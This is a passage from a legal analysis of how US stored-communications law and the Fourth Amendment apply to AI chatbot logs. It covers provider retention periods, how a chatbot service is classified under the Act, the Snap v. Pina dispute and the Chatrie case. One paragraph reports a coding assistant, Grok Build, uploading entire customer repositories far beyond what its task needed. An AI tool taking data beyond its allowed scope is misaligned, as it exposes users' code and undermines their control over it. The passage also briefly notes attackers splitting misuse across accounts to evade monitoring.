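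In an April 2013 letter, which Ceresney (2015) attached to his Senate testimony, *Testimony on Updating the Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, SEC chair Mary Jo White described two people accused of inflating a retailer's results. One had emailed himself a note saying that "fake credits" were being used to hit quarterly targets. Almost a year after the SEC subpoenaed him, he still had not produced his personal email, and the agency got the message from his provider instead. White added that people would be less forthcoming if they knew the SEC could not check their answers against the provider's copy.

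Supporters of the bill replied that the agencies could demand the messages from the user. The bill expressly preserved the agencies' power to subpoena the sender or recipient, and to subpoena a company for its employees' work email. If someone ignores the subpoena, Salgado pointed out, a court can order compliance and punish refusal with fines, a default judgment or jail. The user can also object that a message is irrelevant or is a confidential exchange with a lawyer, which is hard for an email provider to do. Privacy groups worried that the SEC might pass what it got by subpoena to criminal prosecutors, who would then have the email without a warrant.

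The SEC's own record weakened its case. White told a House subcommittee in April 2015 that, to her knowledge, the SEC had not "to date" subpoenaed providers (Nextgov, *SEC Reveals It Doesn't Use Email Snooping Power It Defends*, 2015). Ceresney said in his written answers that the SEC had subpoenaed them before *Warshak*, but had since done so only with the subscriber's consent, out of deference to the debate in Congress. When asked which cases the SEC had been unable to bring as a result, he said it could not tell because it did not know what was in emails it had never seen. That was a fair answer, but it left Congress without evidence that the limit had harmed the SEC's enforcement work.

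Still, a subpoena to the user is no help if the user has died, fled abroad, or cannot be shown to own the account. For users who can be reached but say they no longer have the messages, privacy groups proposed letting agencies require them to retrieve the messages from the provider. The SEC proposed trying the user first and then the provider, with notice to the user and a chance to object before a judge. White's 2013 letter had gone further and suggested a standard of proof comparable to that for a warrant, which would have met much of the privacy objection.

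Ceresney argued that the Constitution already allowed the SEC's approach. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency may demand records without a warrant if the recipient can first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Warshak had no such chance, because the government kept the demands secret until long after it had his email. But the Sixth Circuit required a warrant whenever the government compels a commercial provider to disclose a subscriber's email, whether or not it does so in secret, and Salgado saw no reason to exempt civil agencies, which are "still government agencies".

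### What still depends on the text of the Act

Outside the Sixth Circuit, a judge can still treat the 180-day rule as valid. The House Judiciary Committee noted in 2016 that no other federal appeals court had held that all communications content requires a warrant. McCutcheon argues that the Supreme Court has since effectively adopted *Warshak*, because every justice in *Carpenter* joined an opinion that discussed it favorably. That makes the Court unlikely to uphold a subpoena for someone's private email. But *Carpenter* was about location records, so the justices' statements about email were not part of the holding.

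State and local investigators face fewer limits than federal ones. The Act covers them, but the Justice Department's policy does not, and state courts generally do not have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of the Constitution. If the detective in the fraud case works in a state with no stricter law, the practical obstacle to using a subpoena for the year-old email is the provider. Google would refuse, but a small hosting company with no legal department might comply with a demand that matches the wording of a federal statute, since contesting it would cost money and the Act does not require providers to resist.

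The suspect could then ask the trial court to exclude the email. The Act offers no such remedy, so the suspect would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. Even a judge who agreed with *Warshak* could admit the email because the detective had relied in good faith on a statute that Congress has never repealed. The defense could answer that, after *Warshak* and the Justice Department's change of policy, a reasonable officer should have known to get a warrant. That argument has grown stronger since 2010, but until a court with authority over the detective's cases rules on the question, the prosecution can still cite the statute to argue good faith.

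## What AI providers store from conversations and for how long

The fraud suspect's conversation with the chatbot is about a year old. The AI company may have already deleted it, or may hold several copies in different systems, each with its own deletion date. Either would complicate the 180-day rule, which Congress wrote for a single message with one arrival date.

### From the prompt to the stored copies

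Suppose the suspect used a free ChatGPT account, asked for help wording the invoices and uploaded a draft. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the prompt and the file, along with non-content data such as the IP address, the device and the time of the request. If the suspect had connected another service to the account, OpenAI could also collect data from that service.

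After the model answers, OpenAI saves the exchange to the account's history. A provider's stored record can include more than the user sees on the screen. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Google's chatbot, lists chat summaries, "personalised insights" and "model thinking steps" among the data Google collects. Thinking steps are the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.

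Copies and extracts of a conversation can then go to other systems:

- Safety review: automated classifiers check chats for violations of the provider's rules. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps the classifiers' scores as well as the chats they flag, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.
- Human review: Google has people read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors.
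- Training data: the provider may use chats to train later models, usually after removing identifying details.
- Memory: the provider stores facts about the user, such as a job or an interest, and feeds them to the model in later chats.
- Advertising: on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper Go plan, the ad system uses the current chat and, if the user's settings allow it, past chats and memory. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a separate history of the ads a user has seen and the topics that helped select them.

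### What remains after the user deletes a chat

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat only hides it and doesn't change the retention period. If the Act covers OpenAI, a preservation request that arrives before the permanent deletion would oblige the company to keep the deleted chat.

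Other copies can last longer. If ChatGPT saved the draft invoice to the user's file library, the file stays there until the user deletes it separately, as does a saved memory. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete the memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and anything else that contains it. OpenAI may also keep a deleted chat if it banned the content or account for breaking its rules, or if the law requires it to keep the chat. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in the *New York Times* copyright case.

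Deleting a chat also does not remove training copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and disconnected from the account. Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years if the user has allowed training. It says it will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in any training run already under way and in any model already trained. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify de-identified data "unless required by law", so the government may still be able to gain access to it.

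Users can also unintentionally cause a provider to keep a chat longer by giving feedback. When someone rates one of Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Google collects up to 24 hours of recent chats along with feedback, and keeps what its reviewers read for up to three years.

### Retention periods compared

The table shows the periods that applied in late 2026. Microsoft released a new version of its Copilot app on August 18, 2026, but the figures for saved Copilot chats come from the Microsoft FAQ for the earlier version. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its periods for deleted, private and business chats come from clauses quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and its entry for saved chats comes from Comparitech's *Is Grok safe*. Dashes mark periods that these documents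 do not specify.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Microsoft (Copilot) | SpaceXAI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 18 months by default | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | — | Up to 30 days |
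| Temporary or private chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours | — | Up to 30 days |
| Chats flagged for safety | Longer if needed; no fixed limit | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | — | — |
| Copies for training | De-identified copies; no fixed limit | De-identified copies, up to 5 years | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | — | — |
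| Business or API traffic | Up to 30 days for most API logs | Up to 30 days for the API | Separate terms may apply | The customer's administrators set the period | Up to 30 days after the session |

Most deleted and temporary chats are erased before day 181. Saved ChatGPT conversations are kept past that point unless the user or an employer's policy removes them first. Gemini keeps chats for 18 months by default, about a year past the 180-day mark, but users can choose a three-month setting that deletes them before then. If the 180-day rule governed chat logs, their protection would depend partly on auto-delete settings that many users have probably never opened.

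Anthropic is most likely to keep a conversation for two years if its safety classifiers flagged the conversation as suspicious, even by mistake. An innocent question about poisons could therefore stay on record longer than an ordinary chat that the user deleted.

### What providers may do with the content

The rights a provider reserves over its users' content can affect which tier of the Act covers a chat log. Those rights differ between companies and change often.

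OpenAI may train its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic may do so if the user allows it, and Google may if the user has left the "Keep activity" setting on. BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a third-party guide last checked in June 2026, reports that Grok's maker trains on chats by default but lets users opt out. Microsoft trained on conversations in the earlier Copilot app unless users opted out, but it now says it does not use prompts, responses or files from the new app to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath its products.

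Human reviewers can still read chats after a user turns off training. Google uses them to protect itself, its users and the public even when "Keep activity" is off, and it warns users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. In the earlier Copilot app, Microsoft offered no opt-out from human review. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. This resembles the kind of clause whose effect the Sixth Circuit left undecided in *Warshak*.

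The companies differ most in how they use conversations for advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. It selects ads partly based on what the user is discussing, but it does not give conversations to advertisers, who receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalization, and ads then depend only on the current chat. In the earlier Copilot app, Microsoft could use conversation history to personalize ads if the user's settings allowed both personalization and personalized ads. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes.

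OpenAI's policy allows the company to give information to the authorities without a formal demand, for example if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, its limits on voluntary disclosure would override that clause.

### Business accounts and zero retention

Many people use AI models through other companies' products. A bank or shop, for example, may build its own chatbot on OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which passes each customer's prompt to OpenAI and returns the answer. OpenAI says it keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, and that the logs may contain prompts and responses. Some API features also store whole conversations until the business deletes them. An investigator looking for an older conversation would often do better to ask the bank or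 shop, which may have kept its own log.

OpenAI saves chats on its Business and Enterprise workplace plans indefinitely unless the user deletes them, but the owner of an Enterprise account can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. If an employer chose the minimum, its employees' saved chats would normally be deleted before day 181.

Some business customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. At OpenAI, this requires the company's approval and has exceptions. Encrypted data derived from a prompt can stay on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

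In 2026 these agreements became harder to maintain for the strongest models. Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and it has since applied the same default to their successors, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The company did this because some misuse is visible only across many requests. A hacker might split an attack into small tasks across several accounts so that each request looks harmless, and a system that discards each exchange immediately cannot connect them. After customers in regulated industries objected, Anthropic offered eligible ones a temporary return to zero retention.

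Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps such a promise. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (July 2026) reported that a security researcher had caught Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, copying customers' entire code repositories to storage the company controlled. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI said it never retained data from customers with zero-retention agreements, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

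### Designs that keep the provider from reading chats

A stronger protection is to make the provider unable to read what it stores. Ordinary encryption is not enough, because a company that holds the keys can decrypt a chat when it receives a warrant.

With client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts the data and keeps the key. This works well for saved history, and Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that stores past chats this way. It does not work for a live conversation, because the model needs readable text to answer. Sealed server hardware is meant to protect live conversations. The device checks that the server is running software that outsiders can inspect, then encrypts the prompt for that server, which is built to keep its operator's staff out. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests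 that its devices could not handle themselves.

The companies that run the big consumer chatbots cannot adopt these designs and keep their current policies, because human review and training, as OpenAI and Google describe them, need text that the company can read.

OpenAI and Anthropic have developed a compromise between zero retention and safety monitoring for business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published in August 2026, previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI has since added the option to its developer documentation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement,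 which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from fall 2026. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and they receive the warnings and investigate them with their own staff.

These systems leave the readable copy with the customer, so a detective who wanted a bank employee's prompts would have to get them from the bank. OpenAI also offers a version that keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and it excludes those logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". Because of that exception, it is uncertain whether this version would prevent police with a warrant from reading the logs.

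Google's handling of location data is a precedent for redesigning a product so that the provider has less data to hand over. Police used to ask Google for a list of everyone whose phone had been near a crime scene. Google complied for years, then changed how it stores the data, which, according to EFF, made such lists difficult or impossible to produce.

### How a chat log differs from mail on a 1986 server

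In 1986, email companies carried messages that their customers had written to other people. An AI chat log also contains replies written by the provider's own software, and these may reveal more than the user's messages. For example, a suspect may type one line asking for help with a false invoice, and the model's reply may contain the invoice's full text.

In 1986, a message stored for more than 180 days was probably unusual. ChatGPT now keeps conversations by default until someone deletes them, so an old chat may survive only because the user never thought to delete it.

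The age of a stored chat can also be hard to determine. An email arrives once, but a user can start a chat in January and return to it in August. Each message could have its own date, but a summary of the whole thread draws on both months. Memory is even harder to date. According to OpenAI, the details that ChatGPT draws from past chats can change as the system updates what is useful to remember. A detail first recorded in January and rewritten in August could count as either nine months old or two months old if a detective asks for it in October.

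## Whether the Act covers chat logs, and in which tier

Congress wrote the Act's definitions for email companies and data-processing firms, so a court has to decide how a chatbot fits them before it can say what the detective needs. Courts have settled parts of this for email and websites but have had few chances to consider chatbots. Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that tools like ChatGPT gained enormous numbers of users long before judges had a chance to apply the definitions to them. For now, most claims about chat logs rest on commentators' arguments or the Act's text alone.

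### Whether a prompt is a communication if only a machine receives it

The Act protects the contents of communications, and in ordinary speech a communication passes between people. When the fraud suspect asked the chatbot for help with the invoices, probably nobody at the AI company read the request. A prosecutor could argue that the suspect was operating a machine, like someone typing figures into a calculator, rather than communicating with anyone.

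The statute's text offers little support for that argument. The U.S. Code defines an electronic communication as any transfer of writing, images, sounds, data and the like by wire or a similar system, and does not require a human recipient. Pell and Salgado (2026) reach the same conclusion from the legislative history in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. Stephanie Pell is a Brookings fellow and former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado is the former Google executive who testified for the repeal bill. In a passage Pfefferkorn quotes, they write that a prompt to an AI service counts as the contents of an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant".

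The Act's rules for remote computing services support treating a prompt as a communication even if no human reads it. Those rules protect "communications" that a customer sends to a company's computer for storage or processing. When a hospital sent its records to a data-processing firm in 1986, a machine received them, and Congress still called them communications. If a communication needed a human reader, the hospital's records would not qualify either, and the rules would protect almost nothing.

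Pfefferkorn adds an argument from cases about websites. When someone visits a website, the browser sends information to a server and the server sends data back, with no person at the other end. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that these transmissions are electronic communications. They have disagreed more about which parts are contents, but they have treated search queries and what users type into website forms as contents. A prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query on this point and, if anything, usually reveals more of what the user is thinking.

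The model's reply raises a separate problem because the user did not write it. Pfefferkorn considers it content too, whether text, image or video, because it conveys the substance of an electronic communication. The Act also specifically covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what an RCS customer sent. In 1986 that might have been a hospital's monthly totals. A false invoice that a model drafts from a one-line request also results from processing what the customer sent, even though the model wrote most of the words.

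Some other data that AI companies store is harder to classify. A chat summary or a remembered fact about the user comes from processing the user's messages and conveys part of their meaning, so it looks like content. A safety classifier's score is less clear. A high fraud score reveals something about what the user wrote, but the company produces the score for its own use, and the RCS rules cover only what a company holds on the customer's behalf.

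### Which kind of service an AI company provides

The definition of an ECS, read literally, covers ChatGPT because it lets people send prompts and receive replies. The same reading would cover an airline's website, where customers send travel dates and receive a list of flights. But in 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue had not become an ECS simply by running such a website. So data passing between a customer and a website can be an electronic communication, as in Pfefferkorn's cases, without making the website's owner an ECS.

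An AI company has a stronger argument than JetBlue did for being an electronic communication service (ECS), because it sells the conversation itself, while JetBlue sold flights. But the telephone and email companies Congress had in mind carried messages between their customers and other people. A chatbot app that also let users message each other would be an ECS for those messages. It is uncertain whether the app is an ECS for a user's conversation with the model.

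Chatbots fit better in the RCS category, which covers storage and processing services offered to the public. A chatbot user sends text to a company's computer, which processes it, returns a result and usually stores both. This is much like what data-processing firms did in 1986, although the processing is far more elaborate. Pfefferkorn reads Pell and Salgado as arguing that AI companies are at least RCS providers, and she thinks they implicitly argue that the companies are ECS providers too. She concludes that AI companies are one or the other, or both.

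Federal investigators seem to accept that the Act applies to chat logs. The agent who sought the 2025 warrant to OpenAI cited the provisions on ECS content, RCS content and account records together, without saying which kind of provider OpenAI was. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants, so the citation is weak evidence of a considered position.

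Coverage can depend on the product. OpenAI and its competitors offer their services to the public, as an RCS must, but a university that runs a model solely for its own staff and students does not. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API is probably neither an ECS nor an RCS because, like JetBlue, it uses the technology to deal with its own customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not govern access to records held by a party to the communication. The Act would therefore not prevent a detective from subpoenaing the bank's copy of a conversation, even if it protected OpenAI's copy.

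Classification also matters beyond police requests for chat logs. In *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, Pervaiz (2026) examines how the two definitions apply to services that use AI and notes that they also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the CLOUD Act, which deals with access to data across borders. If a court held that AI companies were neither ECS nor RCS providers, the government could find it harder to use other powers that depend on the same definitions. It therefore has some reason not to argue that AI companies fall outside the Act, even when doing so would make a chat log easier to get.

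### Why a saved chat resembles opened email

Even if an AI company is an ECS, the 180-day rule applies only to content in electronic storage. The dispute over whether opened email remains in electronic storage matters more for chatbots than for email, because almost no chat logs resemble unopened email. The prompt reaches the model within seconds, and the reply appears on the user's screen as the model produces it. The closest equivalent to unopened email may be a report that an AI agent finishes overnight and the user has not yet opened.

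On the traditional understanding, a saved conversation leaves electronic storage within seconds. After that, the warrant rule would no longer protect it, and only the rules for remote computing services could apply.

*Theofel* and *Hately*, the appeals court decisions on opened email, support the opposite conclusion. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) reads them as holding that a provider stores data for backup protection when it keeps the data so the user can return to it. A chatbot's history serves that purpose. Under this approach, the warrant rule would protect a saved chat for 180 days, provided that the AI company is an ECS.

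But *Theofel* made an exception for messages that a user keeps only on a remote computing service, and most people probably keep no other copy of their chatbot conversations. *Hately* is more helpful to users, but it concerned email from other people that a college's system had carried. To apply it to a chatbot, a court would have to extend it to a company that may not be an ECS and to messages that no other person sent.

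### The condition that content be held "solely" for the customer

If an AI company is an RCS, the Act protects the content it holds only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer and is "not authorized to access the contents" to provide any other service. This condition appears in both the rule on what a provider may disclose voluntarily and the rule on what the government can compel.

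In 2024, a dispute in a California murder case depended on the meaning of those words. Prosecutors accused Adrian Pina of fatally shooting his brother Samuel. Pina's lawyers hoped to show that Samuel had been violent, so they sought two years of his posts and messages from Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, and Snap, which runs Snapchat. The companies said that the Act forbade them to give the messages to a defendant but that they would have complied with a search warrant. The prosecutor could have sought one but declined, calling the request a "fishing expedition". The trial judge ordered the companies to hand over the messages anyway.

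Snap and Meta challenged the order. In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not protect the messages, because users had agreed to let the companies use their content for the companies' own business. Meta's terms let it analyze messages to select advertisements. Snap's terms let it review content "at any time and for any reason" and use it to develop new services. Tani Cantil-Sakauye, then California's chief justice, had explored the court's theory in a separate opinion in 2020 and urged lower courts to consider it.

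The court found the RCS part of the case fairly simple because both companies conceded that they did not hold the content solely for storage or processing, and that their terms let them use it for business purposes. They therefore did not meet the condition for RCS content. The court then extended this reasoning to ECS content. It accepted that the companies stored messages partly as backups for their users, but held that the messages were not in electronic storage because the companies also kept them for their own profit.

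Snap had offered a different reading of the RCS condition, which Pell and Salgado share. They stress the word "if" and argue that the requirement to hold content "solely" for storage or processing applies only when the customer has not authorized the company to do anything else with it. If the customer has given wider permission, the content is still protected. The California Court of Appeal thought this made "little sense", because people who let a company use their content for its own purposes can expect less privacy.

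Neither reading is satisfying. Pell and Salgado give "if" its normal meaning, but their reading protects content more readily when the customer lets the company do more with it. The court avoids that result by treating the two halves of the sentence as separate requirements, as though Congress had written "and". This makes the condition clearer but excludes a very large share of modern online services.

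Pell and Salgado also argue that a company is still providing "processing" when it analyzes content to choose advertisements, find illegal material or detect security threats. That seems right for security, which the customer needs as much as the company does. The argument is harder to accept for advertising, because the Act refers to storage and processing services "to such subscriber or customer", and targeted advertising mainly serves advertisers. The article discloses that Salgado consults for Meta, but the argument can be judged against the Act's text.

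The court's treatment of ECS content seems weaker. Congress used "solely" in the RCS rules but left it out of the definition of electronic storage, which refers to storage "for purposes of backup protection". Pell and Salgado point out that the definition doesn't require backup to be the provider's only purpose. In its petition for review, Snap argued that the ruling conflicted with decisions of the Ninth and Fourth Circuits, the courts that decided *Theofel* and *Hately*.

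The ruling could affect more than murder defendants. If the Act does not protect content, a company can sell it or volunteer it to the police without violating the Act. The California Court of Appeal answered that a company's contracts with its users would still restrict it, and that customers would leave a company known for disclosing their messages. The court also doubted that police would try to use only a subpoena, since California law and federal decisions already require a warrant. These protections come from outside the Act, and not every state has a law like California's.

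The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024 but had still not ruled two years later. At the Lectern's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026) reported on September 8 that the court had not yet sent the letter that precedes oral argument, although the parties had finished their main briefs in January 2025. The law firm that owns the blog filed a brief in the case.

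Groups on both sides have also filed briefs. ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that the Act protects communications even if the provider also uses them for its own business. EFF, joined by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, asked the court not to weaken the Act. For the defense, Landis, Guneratne and colleagues suggested in *Snap v. Pina* that the court could hold that the Act gives providers no privilege to withhold evidence from a defendant. That would give Pina's lawyers the messages without deciding what "solely" means. Even a broad ruling from the state's highest court would not bind federal judges, who interpret federal statutes for themselves.

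### Training, safety review and advertising

If other courts adopted the *Pina* ruling, most consumer chatbots would probably fail the condition, though the reason and the degree of certainty vary by chatbot.

Training a model on the suspect's chats is one of the uses hardest to describe as storage or processing for the suspect, because the company is building a product for all its customers. Snap's permission to use content to develop new services was similar, and the court relied on it. Pell and Salgado would answer that improving a service over time is part of providing it. That argument is more convincing for a spam filter than for a new model the company will sell separately.

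The condition concerns what the company is "authorized" to do, so the customer's settings could matter. Suppose two people type the same prompt on the same day, but one has turned off training, so the company has permission to train on only one conversation. If training were its only other use of chats, the Act would protect only the conversation with training turned off. A detective normally couldn't know the setting before choosing which legal process to use.

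Advertising weakens a claim of protection at least as much. An earlier California decision, which the California Court of Appeal followed, named targeted advertising as a use that could cause content to lose its protection. On the court's reading, the fraud suspect's free ChatGPT account would not meet the condition even with ad personalization turned off, because OpenAI would still use the current chat to select ads. A paid account without ads might meet it if the user had also turned off training.

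Users generally cannot turn off safety review. If checking customers' content for crime or abuse costs a provider the Act's protection for that content, almost every large chatbot fails the condition, as does any email service that scans attachments for malware. Pell and Salgado use the email example to show how far the ruling could extend. A court could limit this effect by treating safety checks as part of the processing that customers ask for. That reasoning would be easier to justify for an automated scan than for a copy that the company keeps for two years for its own investigations, after the customer has deleted the chat.

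Business customers have the strongest claim under the condition, particularly if their contracts forbid training and they control the storage. The "subscriber or customer" is then usually the employer. If the government used a subpoena, it could satisfy the Act by notifying the employer, and the employee who typed the prompts might not find out.

The condition applies only to content, so reading it strictly also produces an odd result for account records. A company can meet the basic definition of an RCS while holding content that falls outside the content rules. The Act would then require a 2703(d) order or a warrant for a detailed log of when the suspect used the chatbot, but would set no rule for the conversation itself. Congress presumably did not intend to protect the log better than the conversation, which is a reason to doubt the strict reading.

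### Whether the AI company can consent to disclosure

The Act lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of the sender or of "an addressee or intended recipient". This exception is simple for email, where an accomplice who received a suspect's message can give it to the police even if the suspect objects. A chatbot user, however, exchanges messages only with the company's own model. If the company counts as the addressee of the prompt and the sender of the reply, it could consent to its own disclosure of both, and the Act would hardly restrict what it disclosed voluntarily.

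The website cases make this argument stronger. They treat an exchange with a company's server as a communication, which supports treating a prompt as one. But if the company is on the other end of the exchange, it looks like a party to it. A customer who fills in a form on a bank's website is writing to the bank, and the bank can use the Act's exception for recipients. Someone who relies only on the website cases to argue that the Act covers prompts may therefore have trouble explaining why the AI company cannot consent to disclosing them.

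Pell and Salgado's argument from the legislative history avoids this problem. If a communication needs no second party, a prompt can be a communication even without an addressee. The user is then operating a service, as the hospital was, and the service works through the company's computer.

The Act's structure favors this second view. For an RCS, the consent exception also lets the subscriber agree to disclosure. An RCS must receive its customers' data to store or process it. If receiving data made a company the addressee, every RCS could consent to its own disclosures and would hardly ever need to ask the subscriber, so the prohibition on disclosure would restrain almost no one. A court would need a strong reason to read the exception that way.

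Chatbots still differ from the data-processing firms of 1986. People address a chatbot in conversation, and some form emotional attachments to it. A user who asks Claude for advice might naturally call Claude the intended recipient. That would not necessarily make Anthropic the recipient, since most users do not mean to write to the company's staff. The distinction is harder to maintain when a user reports a problem or sends feedback on an answer, because the user then means the company to receive something. The company can reasonably claim to be the addressee of at least the feedback.

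A provider might also rely on its users' consent. The House committee wrote in 1986 that if a service spells out its conditions for disclosure in rules available to users, it would be appropriate to infer that users consent to disclosures consistent with those rules. The California Court of Appeal quoted the passage in discussing an earlier case about posts that users had made public. OpenAI could cite the passage to defend the clause that lets it inform the authorities when it decides that someone has broken the law. A court might hesitate to infer consent from such a broad clause, especially since few people have read it. If such clauses were enough, companies could remove most of the Act's limits on voluntary disclosure by rewriting their terms.

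Either kind of consent allows a provider to disclose data but does not require it to, so the provider can still insist on legal process.

### The same chat after 10 days and after 200

Suppose the detective wants a saved conversation from the company that runs the chatbot. The table shows what section 2703, read literally, requires when the conversation is 10 days old and when it is 200 days old. It leaves out the Fourth Amendment, state law and the company's own policy, any of which may require more.

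| How a court classifies the saved chat | 10 days old | 200 days old | Support for this classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup storage by an ECS | Warrant | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | *Theofel* and *Hately*, but only for email |
| Content held by an RCS that meets the "solely" condition | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | The definition of an RCS; Pell and Salgado on AI companies |
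| Content held by an RCS that fails the "solely" condition | No rule in the Act | No rule in the Act | California Court of Appeal, but only for social media and under review |
| Content held by a company that is neither an ECS nor an RCS | No rule in the Act | No rule in the Act | The JetBlue ruling, by a loose analogy |

If a company is both an ECS and an RCS, the first row applies to copies in electronic storage and the RCS rows apply to all other copies.

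A chat's age matters only in the first row, because RCS content has no 180-day warrant period. A 10-day-old chat in that row would lose the warrant requirement if it stayed on the ECS's server for another 171 days, or immediately if a court moved it to the second row. If a court moved it to either of the last two rows, the Act would not require the government to notify the user, even when it used a subpoena.

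These results make it hard to accept Pfefferkorn's conclusion that the Act requires a warrant for prompts and replies, at least as a description of its text. She shows that prompts and replies are probably contents and that AI companies are probably covered, but section 2703 does not require a warrant for all covered content. Investigators' use of warrants for chatbot data is better evidence of their practice since *Warshak* than of what the statute requires. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant for all content because, under some interpretations of the current rules, the government does not need one for old messages or for those the user has already seen.

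The fraud suspect's conversation is about a year old, so which row applies matters less than it would for a recent chat. The Act does not require a warrant in any of them. If the company is an ECS storing a backup, or an RCS that meets the condition, the detective can use a subpoena and notify the customer, or delay the notice if there are grounds. If the company's permission to use the chat for advertising takes it outside the content rules, the Act would not cover the conversation, so an ordinary subpoena would satisfy it.

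## Whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for chat logs

Section 2703 does not require a warrant for the fraud suspect's year-old conversation, no matter how a court classifies the AI company. The Fourth Amendment is the most likely reason the detective would still need one. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, or whether the third-party doctrine defeats it. Eight weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone locations. The decision does not mention AI, but it is now the best guide to how the Court might treat a chat log.

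### What Carpenter changed

*Chatrie* builds on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores and wanted to know where his phone had been. They used a 2703(d) order instead of a warrant to get phone company logs of the antennas his phone had connected to. One company handed over 127 days of records, and a judge ordered another to provide seven days.

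The government argued that Carpenter had given his location to the phone companies, just as Miller had given checks to a bank. The Court disagreed for two reasons. First, a log of someone's movements reveals far more than deposit slips or dialed numbers, because it can show visits to doctors, political offices and private homes. Second, people do not share their location in the ordinary sense, because a phone sends it automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one.

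The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, so the process Congress had authorized was not enough. But it called the decision narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and did not decide whether police could get less than a week of records without a warrant.

### The robbery behind Chatrie

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a cell phone beforehand, but the police could not identify him. On June 14 they applied for a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data about phones that were in a given area at a given time. They addressed it to Google, whose Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had turned the feature on.

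The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each person's movements, including those outside the 150-meter radius. The officers then picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

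Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held instead that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question.

The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons.

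### Why two hours of data was enough

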